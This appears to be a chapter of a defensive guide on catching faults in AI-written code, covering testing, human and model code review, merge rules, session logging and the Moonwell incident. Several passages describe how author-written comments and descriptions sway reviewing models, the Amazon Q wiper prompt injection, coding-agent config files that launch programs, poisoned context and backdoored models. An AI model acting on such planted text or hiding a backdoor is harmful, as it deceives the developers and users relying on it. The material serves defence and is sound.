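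Tests are weakest against altered logic that depends on a rare input. Even accidental faults can be triggered so rarely that tests miss them. Of the 48 programs that passed all 200 tests in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 21 later failed on some of a million further inputs. Most of those 21 failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

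An attacker can make the triggering input far rarer than that, just as a backdoor's trigger can be missing from 3,000 test prompts. Suppose someone alters the invoice function so that it checks ownership correctly for every account except one, which may read everything. With a million possible accounts, the team would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of trying that account. If the condition depends on one value of a 64-bit number, testing every value at a million tests per second would take more than 500,000 years. The small pool of accounts that quickly exposes the ordinary fault would almost certainly not include the attacker's account.

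A coverage report may help if the special condition has its own branch, since ordinary tests will leave that branch unexecuted and someone can ask what it is for. Some fuzzers also try constants from the code as inputs, which can reveal an account number written plainly there. An attempt to formally prove the ownership property would fail, however rare the account. For most code, though, the best chance of catching the condition is for someone to read the change and question why it contains a specific account number.

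## Reviewing the change, by people and by models

A test covers only the cases its author thought of, so some faults survive even good tests. Code review, in which a proposed change is read by someone other than its author before the team merges it, is another chance to catch them. The reviewer can compare the change with its purpose, which a standard scanner has no information about, and with the rest of the system.

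Suppose that the shop already has the correct invoice function, and a coding agent opens a pull request that changes it. According to the description, the pull request adds the account number to every invoice link so that the shop can count visits per customer. In the middle of the diff are these two lines, the first deleted and the second added:

```diff
-    if user.account_id != invoice.account_id:
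+    if user.account_id != int(request.args["account_id"]):
```

Counting visits is no reason to change who may read an invoice, so a reviewer who has read the description should stop here.

### An order for reading the change

Reviewers can easily spend their attention on layout and naming and reach the access check last. For a change that affects access, money or private data, this order puts the important decisions first:

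1. Who may do what. Before reading the code, the reviewer writes down who should be able to do what after the change. Here the rule stays as it was, and only the owning account and support staff may read an invoice. If nothing in the request or the team's documents settles the rule, the reviewer asks someone who knows the product.
2. Where each compared value comes from. The reviewer traces both sides of every access check to their source, as the developer should have done before accepting the code. In the new line, neither value comes from the invoice, and the customer can change one of them.
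3. What the change removed. A deleted check leaves no trace in the finished file, but the diff still shows it. In the example, the function's only mention of the invoice's own account number has disappeared. Deleted tests and altered expected results deserve the same attention.
4. Which dependencies are new. For each new package, the reviewer checks the exact name, the publisher, the version and the reason for adding it. The example adds no package, but access now depends on a number that the link-building code supplies, which it did not before.

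Writing the rule down before reading the code matters because what readable code does can seem intended even when it isn't. Models wrote weaker tests after seeing faulty code, and people may well be influenced in the same way.

The reviewer should then search for unchanged code that uses whatever the change touched. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real vulnerability in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. A change made one function expect a different kind of table number, but an unchanged caller elsewhere still supplied the old kind, so the program could access the wrong table. A reviewer who read only the diff could not have seen the mismatch.

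### What human reviewers find

How often people find a vulnerability depends heavily on whether it looks familiar. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, 105 of them with at least three years of professional experience, to review a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' vacations. For 80 participants, the change contained an SQL injection. For the other 66, it used a number without checking its range, so a negative value benefited the user. The researchers did not mention security before the first review. Afterwards, they told participants that the change contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

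| Fault | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

Both faults come from trusting a user's input, and similar checks would prevent them. But SQL injection is a textbook vulnerability, and many who found it said it was common and easy to notice. To find the other fault, a reviewer had to work out what a user could gain by sending an unusual number. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which some participants mistook for the vulnerability. Those participants may have stopped looking once they found it.

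The invoice fault resembles the unchecked number more than the SQL injection. If reviewers found it as rarely, about four in five of those not told to think about security would miss it. This is discouraging for teams that hope people will catch what scanners miss, because reviewers were much better at finding the SQL injection, which scanners also handle well.

Telling reviewers what to look for can help a great deal. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, ran a second online experiment in which 150 people reviewed a 160-line Java change for registering users. The change contained two vulnerabilities. When a database command failed, it wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log, and it also used MD5, an outdated hash function, to protect passwords. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, and they varied the other instructions:

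| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Across both vulnerabilities, the chance of finding one rose from 12% to 54% when reviewers were instructed, a factor of about four and a half. The paper describes instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The 3% in the first row represents one person, and its 95% confidence interval reaches 15%, but the overall effect is far too large to be due to chance.

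The reviewers' explanations fit this result. Several who had no security instruction said they had been looking at other things, such as structure and readability. Three said finding the weak hash was not their job, one because they assumed a separate security assessment would follow. The 2021 paper also cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

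The checklists added no significant benefit, although the long one had an item for each of the two vulnerabilities and the short one contained only relevant items. The review order above is a kind of checklist, so a team should not expect much from handing it out. If it helps at all, it does so by making someone answer specific questions about the change under review, which neither experiment tested.

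A general instruction may also help less with the invoice fault than with MD5. Both vulnerabilities in the 2022 experiment are well known, and a reviewer who thinks of security is likely to remember them. In the 2021 experiment, the warning led 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection to find it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number. These people had already missed the vulnerability once, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. It is probably better to ask reviewers "Can a customer read someone else's invoice after this change?" than to ask them to check security.

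Time spent reading also seems to matter. In the 2022 experiment, people who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, even after the researchers adjusted for instructions and experience. The link was unclear for the weak hash. The researchers did not assign reading times, so the slower reviewers may simply have been more careful.

In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar, self-contained code that the researchers had written. The changes were more than twice as long as the median AI-written pull request at the company with the doubling target. Reviewers who know their product and read smaller changes may do better, but that company's reviewers also had many more changes to read, which could easily cancel the advantage.

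### Eight models on 265 real vulnerabilities

SecPRBench, a benchmark published by Yang and colleagues in October 2026, is a demanding test of model reviewers. It contains 265 changes that each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine widely used projects, including the Firefox browser, V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and OpenSSL, which handles encrypted connections. Developers repaired these vulnerabilities between January 2025 and June 2026. The benchmark uses each original change with all its unrelated edits, and the median change touches four files and 173 lines. Many earlier benchmarks created their faulty changes by undoing a later repair, which centers the diff on the lines relevant to the vulnerability.

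The researchers traced each vulnerability to the change that introduced it. For most of the 265 cases, they then ran the same exploit on the code before the change, after the change, and after the repair, and required it to work only on the second version. People decided the 48 cases that such checks could not settle.

Each model received the diff, the commit message and the full codebase, but not the project's history or web access. It could search the code and report any number of findings. In a separate call, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether any finding explained the actual cause of the vulnerability, so a vague warning about the right line did not count.

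| Model | Recall, all faults | Recall, logic errors | Findings per faulty change | Findings per repaired change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 69.8% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 67.4% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 62.8% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 61.6% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 44.2% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 43.0% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 44.2% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
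| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 18.6% | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The differences among the top four could be due to chance, so price and speed are better reasons to choose between them. A review cost an estimated $0.44 and took 1.4 minutes with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with $3.20 and 12.6 minutes with Grok 4.6. GPT-6 luna cost two cents per review and still found more than half of the vulnerabilities. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed, and it missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol had found.

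All eight models did worse on logic errors, with an average of 51.5%, than on memory-safety faults such as reading beyond the end of a buffer, with an average of 73.1%. Part of the gap may come from V8, which was the hardest project and supplied about a third of the logic errors, but every model still showed a gap when the researchers left V8 out. Logic errors made up 13 of the 23 vulnerabilities that no model found.

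These figures do not show that models review better than people, because the changes, faults and scoring all differ from those in the human experiments. They also come from C, C++ and Rust code and from vulnerabilities that someone eventually discovered. A logic error in V8 may have little in common with a faulty ownership check in a web shop, so the 51.5% is only a rough guide to the invoice fault.

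The scoring seems sound, even though Claude Opus 5.5 judged both its own reviews and its competitors'. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge changed only seven verdicts on Opus 5.5's reports, some in its favor and some against it. Each model reviewed each change only once, so the benchmark does not show how much a model's answers vary between runs.

In about two thirds of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the vulnerability but described a different problem. One nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight models flagged that file, and four of them reported a memory leak, meaning that the program never freed the memory, which is close to the opposite of the truth. A developer following this advice might try to fix the leak and leave the vulnerability in place. *From Verdict to Diagnosis*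 (2026), which presents another benchmark for security review, therefore scores whether a reviewer blocks a bad pull request separately from whether it identifies the reason.

A finding that points to the right code but misdiagnoses the problem could still be useful if it makes a person look there. SecPRBench did not test this, but a team is more likely to benefit from such findings if it examines the code each one points to before accepting or dismissing it.

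Recall was only weakly linked to the number of changed lines. It depended more on how many files were needed to explain the vulnerability, averaging 69.6% for one file and 38.5% for five or more. This is another reason for the shop to keep the ownership rule in a single function such as `load_own_invoice`.

### False alarms and the cost of reading

SecPRBench does not measure how often models raise false alarms, although one of its results could be mistaken for a false-alarm rate of zero. The models also reviewed a repaired version of every change, and the judge never credited them with finding the removed vulnerability there. The judge credits a finding only if it describes the right fault and that fault is present in the code, so on repaired code a correct judge gives no credit even if a model wrongly reports the removed vulnerability.

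The number of findings is more informative. Depending on the model, 60% to 97% of the repaired changes drew at least one finding. Some of these findings may be genuine, since a change can contain vulnerabilities that the benchmark does not list. Most models reported slightly fewer findings after the repair, which suggests they responded to the fault to some extent.

Suppose that one change in 100 contains a serious vulnerability and that GPT-6 sol comments on ordinary changes as often as it did on the repaired ones. Roughly, for every 100 changes, a team would read about 270 findings and have about a three in four chance of catching the one vulnerability. The assumptions may be wrong in either direction, so a team should count the findings on its own recent changes before it makes model review compulsory.

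Reading only the first finding would save work but miss some detections. Among the detections that could be traced to a specific finding, about 75% came from the first one.

Specialized review products change how many faults are missed and how much people have to read. OpenAI's Codex Security, running GPT-5.6 sol, made fewer findings than the same model in an ordinary coding agent, but its recall was 8.3 percentage points lower and it cost about five times as much. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised the recall of Claude Opus 5.5 from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, but it produced 8.4 findings per change instead of 2.5 and cost about ten times as much. It found six of the vulnerabilities that all eight ordinary reviewers had missed, but each of those reports contained at least 14 findings, so a tired reader could have overlooked the important one.

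All of these vulnerabilities began as mistakes. When someone deliberately hides an attack, reviewing each change as it arrives seems important. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) found that three review tools running Claude Haiku 4.5 detected 50% to 60% of attacks when they reviewed every pull request separately, but 16% to 22% when they reviewed a long series at once.

### Whether the author's words sway a model

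The person or model that introduced a fault may also have written the pull request description and code comments. Researchers disagree about whether this text can lead a reviewing model to dismiss a correct finding.

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments had no statistically significant effect on how often models detected vulnerabilities. Thornton wrote 100 short vulnerable programs in Python, JavaScript and Java and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, reviewed them in 9,366 trials. Misleading comments changed detection rates by between −5 and +4 percentage points. When the code had no comments, the five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities, and the three open ones found 53% to 72%.

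Comments matter much more when a model writes code than when it reviews code. Thornton suggests this is because a model writing code can take its next line from the comment, whereas a reviewing model already has the finished code, and the comment would have to outweigh it.

Other studies found strong effects. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, kept the code fixed and changed only the information around it, such as who had supposedly written it. The verdicts of all eight models shifted. The extra information mainly made the models more or less likely to flag code as vulnerable, and did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that a pull request's description can cause a model to miss known vulnerabilities, and that removing such information led to all the relevant missed vulnerabilities being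 detected. *Trusting the Tool* cites another study, ALIBI, in which misleading comments did get vulnerable code past reviewing models.

The studies may disagree because they tested different things. Thornton set his comments in advance and did not model an attacker who adapts them to the reviewer. He also confirmed that static analysis could detect each of his vulnerabilities, so the faults were probably fairly recognizable. Shahriar and colleagues found that outside information had a stronger effect on vulnerabilities that a model must reason about than on those it can recognize by pattern. The invoice fault is of the first kind. Even in Thornton's test, misses were concentrated in a few difficult types, including complex authorization logic. So for logic faults, a team should assume that the author's words can influence the reviewer.

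Telling the model to ignore those words does not seem to be enough. It did not stop the effect in experiments by Shahriar and colleagues, and the ALIBI study found that keeping the comments from the model worked better than warning it about them. But in Thornton's test, weaker models found fewer vulnerabilities when all comments were removed, because they lost helpful explanations along with the misleading ones.

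Removing the description also removes the stated purpose, which the reviewer needs to compare with the code. A team can take the purpose from another source instead. For the invoice change, the model could first review the diff alongside the shop's written rule on who may read an invoice, without the description or any claims about earlier checks. A second review could then include the description and check whether the code does anything that the description does not mention. The team would keep the findings from both reviews, but would have more to read.

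Thornton had the most success when he gave the models warnings from a static scanner as added evidence and asked them to verify each one. Detection reached 96.9%, and the models found 47% of the vulnerabilities they had previously missed. His samples favored this method because scanners could detect all of them, whereas a scanner would produce no warning for the faulty invoice function.

### Dividing the work

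A model can read every change within minutes and search the rest of the codebase for callers that a hurried person would not look up. This is valuable where many pull requests receive no human review. It is also a much more thorough check than the one in the experiment with planted comments, where a small model screened only finished snippets.

People still have to decide what the rule is, so a person should answer the questions about who may do what and where each value comes from for every change to an access check. It is sensible to do this before reading the model's report, because a clean report might make the person less attentive, and even the best model in SecPRBench missed three in ten logic errors.

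A person should also approve any repair that starts from a model's finding. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes a review process built from several cooperating agents, warns that if one agent reports a vulnerability that doesn't exist, the next could write a needless patch that adds a weakness to sound code. The paper concludes that a human who is accountable for the result has to validate such changes.

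The model that wrote the code should not be its only reviewer. If it misread the ownership rule while writing, it may misread the rule the same way while reviewing. If an attacker poisoned its context, a review in the same session starts from the same poisoned text. If the model has a backdoor, its review may be no more trustworthy than its code. SecPRBench did not compare models on their own code, but the experiments in which models tested their own faulty code give reason for concern about self-review.

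Having a second model, from another developer, review the change in a new session removes some of these problems. The reviewing model should receive the diff, the codebase and the written rule, but not the conversation with the model that wrote the code. Together, Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 found 89.8% of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench, compared with 78.1% for the best of them alone.

The gain is much smaller than the individual scores suggest. If the three models made their mistakes independently, the share of vulnerabilities that all of them missed would be

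(1 − 0.781) × (1 − 0.762) × (1 − 0.747) ≈ 0.013

which is three or four of the 265. They actually missed 27. Adding the other five models reduced that number only to 23, although independent errors would have left practically none. Yang and colleagues cannot say whether these cases are simply hard, whether the models share gaps from similar training data, or whether the judge was too strict. In any case, a fourth or fifth model is unlikely to find much that the first three overlooked, and the money would probably be better spent on an hour of a knowledgeable person's time for the changes that decide who may see or do what.

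## Setting merge rules and tracing a fault afterwards

A team that scans, tests and reviews its code still has to decide which of these checks a change must pass before it merges. Requiring every check for every change would be slow, and adding more checks of the same kind protects less than you would expect from each check's score.

### What three screens catch together

In the experiment with planted comments, the scanner Bandit caught 21.4% of the vulnerable completions, a taint analyzer 32.1% and a small language model 71.0%. If each screen missed faults independently of the others, their combined recall would be

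1 − (1 − 0.214)(1 − 0.321)(1 − 0.710) ≈ 0.845

or 84.5%. Munir and colleagues measured 78.4%. The three screens together therefore missed 21.6% of the faults instead of 15.5%, about 40% more than the calculation predicts.

The overlap in misses matters more to a team that already uses the language model and is considering adding the two scanners. Out of 1,000 faults, the model misses 290. If the tools' misses were independent, the scanners would catch about 135 of those, but in the experiment they caught only 74. Some faults are probably hard for any tool that reads only the code. A second standard scanner would also miss the invoice fault, because it too would lack the ownership rule.

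Before buying another tool, the team should run it on faults that got past its existing checks. If the tool finds two of 20 such faults, it catches about 10% of what the team now misses (with a 95% interval from 3% to 30%), whatever recall the vendor advertises. The team should also count the new false alarms, which can add up even when the tools detect the same faults. Three tools that each flag a different 5% of the sound changes will together flag 15%. A check that uses other information, such as a test written from the requirement, is more likely to catch what the scanners missed.

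### Sorting changes by the damage they could do

Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft from NIST, advise organizations to weigh risk, cost and feasibility when they decide how much effort each security practice deserves. The draft leaves the details to each organization. For the web shop, the rules could look like this:

| What the change touches | Required before the merge |
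|---|---|
| Login, permissions, payments, cryptography | Automated checks, a written requirement, an independent test and a named human reviewer |
| Build scripts, release settings, rule files, agent configuration, the merge rules themselves | The same, with the review finished before any agent or build server with access to keys opens the change |
| Other code that handles customer data | Automated checks, a model review and approval by any colleague |
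| Page layout, wording, internal tools without customer data | Automated checks |

The written requirement states what must and must not happen. Someone who has not seen the code writes the independent test, taking the expected results from that requirement. For a build script, the test could run a trial build in an isolated environment and compare the resulting files and packages with the expected ones. The named reviewer is one person who is accountable for the decision and neither wrote the change nor directed the agent that did.

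Build settings need strict rules because they can release code that nobody has reviewed. This happened to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, in July 2025. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the build configuration contained an access token with inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) describes the addition as a prompt injection meant to destroy data and reports that the extension had more than 964,000 installations. No check stopped the code, but a syntax error by the attacker kept it from running. AWS then revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. To stop a similar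 attack, merge rules must also apply to automated accounts, since the attacker acted through one.

A coding agent's configuration files can do harm before they are merged. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes Adversa AI's research on Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four read project files that can name helper programs, and they start those programs once the developer accepts a prompt that defaults to trusting the project. On a build server, Claude Code shows no prompt. A stranger's pull request could therefore start a program that reads the server's keys while the change is still waiting for review.

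Anthropic rejected the report, arguing that a developer who trusts a folder consents to everything in it. That argument is weak for build servers, where nobody sees the trust prompt. A team should keep keys out of any build of an outsider's pull request. It can also use Claude Code's centrally managed settings to switch off automatic approval of helper programs, although Adversa AI says it has rarely seen companies do this.

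Sorting changes by folder is easy to automate but can put a dangerous change in the wrong class. The pull request described as counting customer visits edited an ordinary page file, yet it changed who could read an invoice. The shop could also apply the strict rules to any diff that adds or deletes a line containing `account_id`, `Forbidden` or `load_invoice`. If all ownership checks are in `load_own_invoice`, the list of terms to check for can be much shorter. The agent that wrote a change should not choose its class.

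The team can check its sorting by having someone read a random sample of the changes that merged on automated checks alone. If none of 50 sampled changes belonged in a stricter class, then probably fewer than 6% of all changes merged this way did.

### The case for lighter rules

Strict rules use up reviewers' time, and tired reviewers may approve changes without reading them. At the pace of the company with the doubling target, a team of ten would open 443 pull requests a month, and reading each for 15 minutes would take 111 hours. If 15% of the changes needed strict review and got 45 minutes each, while the rest passed on automated checks, the reading would take 50 hours. The 15% and the reading times are invented, but they illustrate how a team could triple the time it spends on each important change and still cut the total by more than half.

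False alarms are another reason to block merges sparingly. In the earlier illustration with Bandit's recall, 48 of the scanner's 57 alarms were false. If every alarm blocked a merge, each false one would hold up a sound change. A team could let an alarm block a merge only where the strict rules apply, or only when it comes from a scanner rule that has proved reliable, and show the others as warnings.

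Delay can also harm security directly, because a fix may have to wait for the same approvals as any other change. The rules therefore need an emergency route. They could let one authorized person restore the last approved version or switch off a feature immediately, and leave the full review until afterwards. This route should not allow new logic, or people in a hurry will use it for ordinary work.

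An attacker who knows which classes of change get lighter rules will try to disguise altered logic as a layout change, and neither a list of sensitive words nor a random sample will catch every attempt. Uniform review would close this gap only if reviewers read everything, which the figures from that company make doubtful. None of the studies discussed so far compared the two approaches directly, so the case for sorting changes rests mainly on reviewers' limited reading time.

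### What to record

When a fault comes to light months later, the pull request shows who approved the change but usually not what the model had read. For each change that an agent writes, a team should save four kinds of information:

- The model's exact version, its settings and the version of the agent program.
- The context, including the request, the rule files, a hash or commit for every project file, and the full text of web pages and tool output. A link is not enough because a page can change. The copy should preserve any invisible characters.
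- The agent's actions, including those that needed no approval. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges prompt-injection problems involving commands such as `find` and `grep`, which could run without anyone confirming them. A log of approvals alone would omit these commands.
- The approver, the class of the change, the results of each check and any exception that someone granted.

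The agent program should write this log as it works, because some agents, such as Codex, may later replace a long conversation with a shorter version. The log should be kept on a separate server where the agent can add entries but not edit them. It may contain passwords and customer data, so the team should restrict access and set a deletion date.

Booth and colleagues suggest a policy that specifies what to archive for each release and how long to keep it. Their definition of provenance can include the people and processes that changed a component, so it seems broad enough to cover an agent's session.

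### Replaying the model's work

With such a record, the team can investigate a fault by giving the model the same context again. For the faulty invoice comparison, it could proceed as follows:

1. Run the recorded model version on the full recorded context 20 times in an isolated environment, and count how often the faulty comparison appears. One run isn't enough because chance affects which tokens the software picks.
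2. Remove one outside source, such as a library file, and run the model another 20 times. Repeat this for each source.
3. Start again with only the request and trusted files, then add the outside sources back one at a time. This can reveal two sources that each cause the fault on their own, which step 2 would miss.
4. Give the same context to a model from another developer.

Suppose the fault appears in 17 of 20 runs with the full context, but in only two of 20 when a certain library file is left out. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the file almost certainly influenced the model. The team can then search its records for every other change the model wrote after reading that file.

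| Result of the replay | Likely origin | What to clean up |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one source makes the fault rare | Poisoned context, or an honest mistake in that source | The source, and other changes written with it in the context |
| The fault persists with trusted text only, and other models also make it | A missing requirement or a common model error | The requirement, and similar functions elsewhere |
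| Only one model makes the fault, and only when an irrelevant detail is present | Possibly a backdoor | All code from that model, which the team should stop using |

A replay can show that a source influenced the model, but not that anyone intended harm, because a colleague's careless sample function can have the same effect as one planted by an attacker. The file's history may help, since it shows who added the misleading lines and when. If the provider has withdrawn the model version, the team can try its successor, but the results will be weaker evidence. This method is ordinary debugging by elimination, and it is still unclear how reliably it identifies poisoned context in practice.

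### A missing multiplication at Moonwell

A February 2026 incident at Moonwell shows how a simple logic fault can get through several checks. Moonwell is a lending service that runs as programs on public blockchains. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as collateral. If the collateral becomes worth too little compared with the loan, others may repay part of the debt and take collateral in return, which is called liquidation. Moonwell gets its prices from components called oracles.

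One form of collateral was cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 ether. Its price in dollars is

dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether) ≈ 1.12 × 1,964 ≈ 2,200

The new oracle left out the second factor and reported a price of $1.12.

The fault entered through pull request 578, which was meant to switch Moonwell's remaining markets to a new type of price contract. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, blames the AI for the error and notes that the commit named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. However, the edits it lists as the model's work do not include the faulty setting, so it does not establish who wrote that setting. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first blamed the model later softened his criticism and said senior developers could have made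 the same mistake. The case is therefore best described as a logic fault of unknown authorship in an AI-assisted change.

The model's listed edits included a test that the price is greater than zero, which a price of $1.12 would pass. GitHub Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, none about the missing factor. Human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes in Moonwell's public ballot were in favor.

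The change took effect on February 15 at 6:01 p.m. UTC, and automated traders began liquidating loans within the same block, the blockchain's smallest unit of time. Four minutes later, Moonwell's risk manager noticed the price and cut the borrowing limit to almost nothing, but this did not stop the liquidations. Correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, and nobody could bypass them. The traders took 1,096 cbETH, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. According to a summary on the crypto exchange MEXC's site, about 181 borrowers had net losses totaling $2.68 million. Moonwell proposed to repay about $310,000 at once and the rest over 12 months from future income.

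The decisive failure was in testing. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* quotes Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, who said that automated integration tests normally catch such errors but that Moonwell had no test to check that the price was sensible. A test that required the new price to be within 10% of the old one would have failed immediately, because the price fell by 99.95%. The reviewers also missed the fault, but they had to notice a missing multiplication, while the test needed only an approximate price for cbETH. Moonwell had reason to write such a test, since another wrong price had cost it about $3.7 million three months earlier.

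Under the merge rules above, a price setting would count as payment code. The written requirement would state that the oracle returns dollars per cbETH, and the named reviewer would compare its output with the market price. Moonwell also needed a way to pause liquidations when a price changed implausibly. The five-day delay kept the fault in place, though it may be a sensible protection against hasty or hostile changes.

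People quickly found the pull request, its author and the co-author line in the public record. But that line doesn't show which parts the model wrote or what it had read. Without a log of the session, outsiders cannot tell whether the model invented the faulty setting, copied it from an existing file or never touched it.

### What official guidance and law require

NIST's framework covers generated code only because it covers all code. It describes outcomes, such as protecting software from tampering, and leaves the choice of tools to the organization. Organizations outside government may adopt it voluntarily. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page lists a companion profile for generative AI. This profile adds practices for developing AI models, so it is more relevant to a team that fine-tunes its own coding model than to one that only uses someone else's.

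| Document or duty | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, version 1.1 | Final since February 3, 2022 | Secure development in general |
| NIST profile for generative AI (SP 800-218A) | Final since July 26, 2024 | Developing AI models |
| NIST framework, version 1.2 | Draft of December 17, 2025; comments closed January 30, 2026 | Adds practices for continuing improvement and reliable updates |
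| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Binding since September 11, 2026 | Exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | Binding from December 11, 2027 | Security of products throughout their life |

A team that wants to cite version 1.2 in a contract should first check whether NIST has finalized it. Among the national cyber agencies' publications, the 2023 advisory on access control by CISA and its partners is the most relevant to the invoice fault. It predates today's coding agents, but its advice applies equally to code written by people and by models.

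The Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers that sell products with digital elements in the EU, wherever they are based. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that a manufacturer is responsible whether it develops the product itself or through third parties. By the same logic, using a model to write the code should not reduce the manufacturer's responsibility. Software that customers use only through a browser is not a product under the act, so the web shop's site would probably fall outside it. If the shop sold through a phone app that could not work without its server, both the app and the server code could be covered.

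Since September 11, manufacturers have had 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification after learning of a severe incident or of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification. Manufacturers must also inform affected users (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*). These duties extend to products that were already on the market.

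Finding a fault before anyone exploits it does not by itself trigger mandatory reporting. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the reporting period starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a prompt initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. A severe incident can include an attacker placing malicious code in a product through its release channel, so an attack like the one on Amazon Q would probably be reportable today, even though the code never ran.

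From December 2027, manufacturers must also maintain a risk assessment and keep technical documentation for at least ten years. These rules do not require them to save every agent session for that long, but session records could help explain how a fault got into a product. The records may be useful much sooner, because the early warning about a severe incident must indicate whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act. A team without records of what its agent read would have only 24 hours to work that out from the code.
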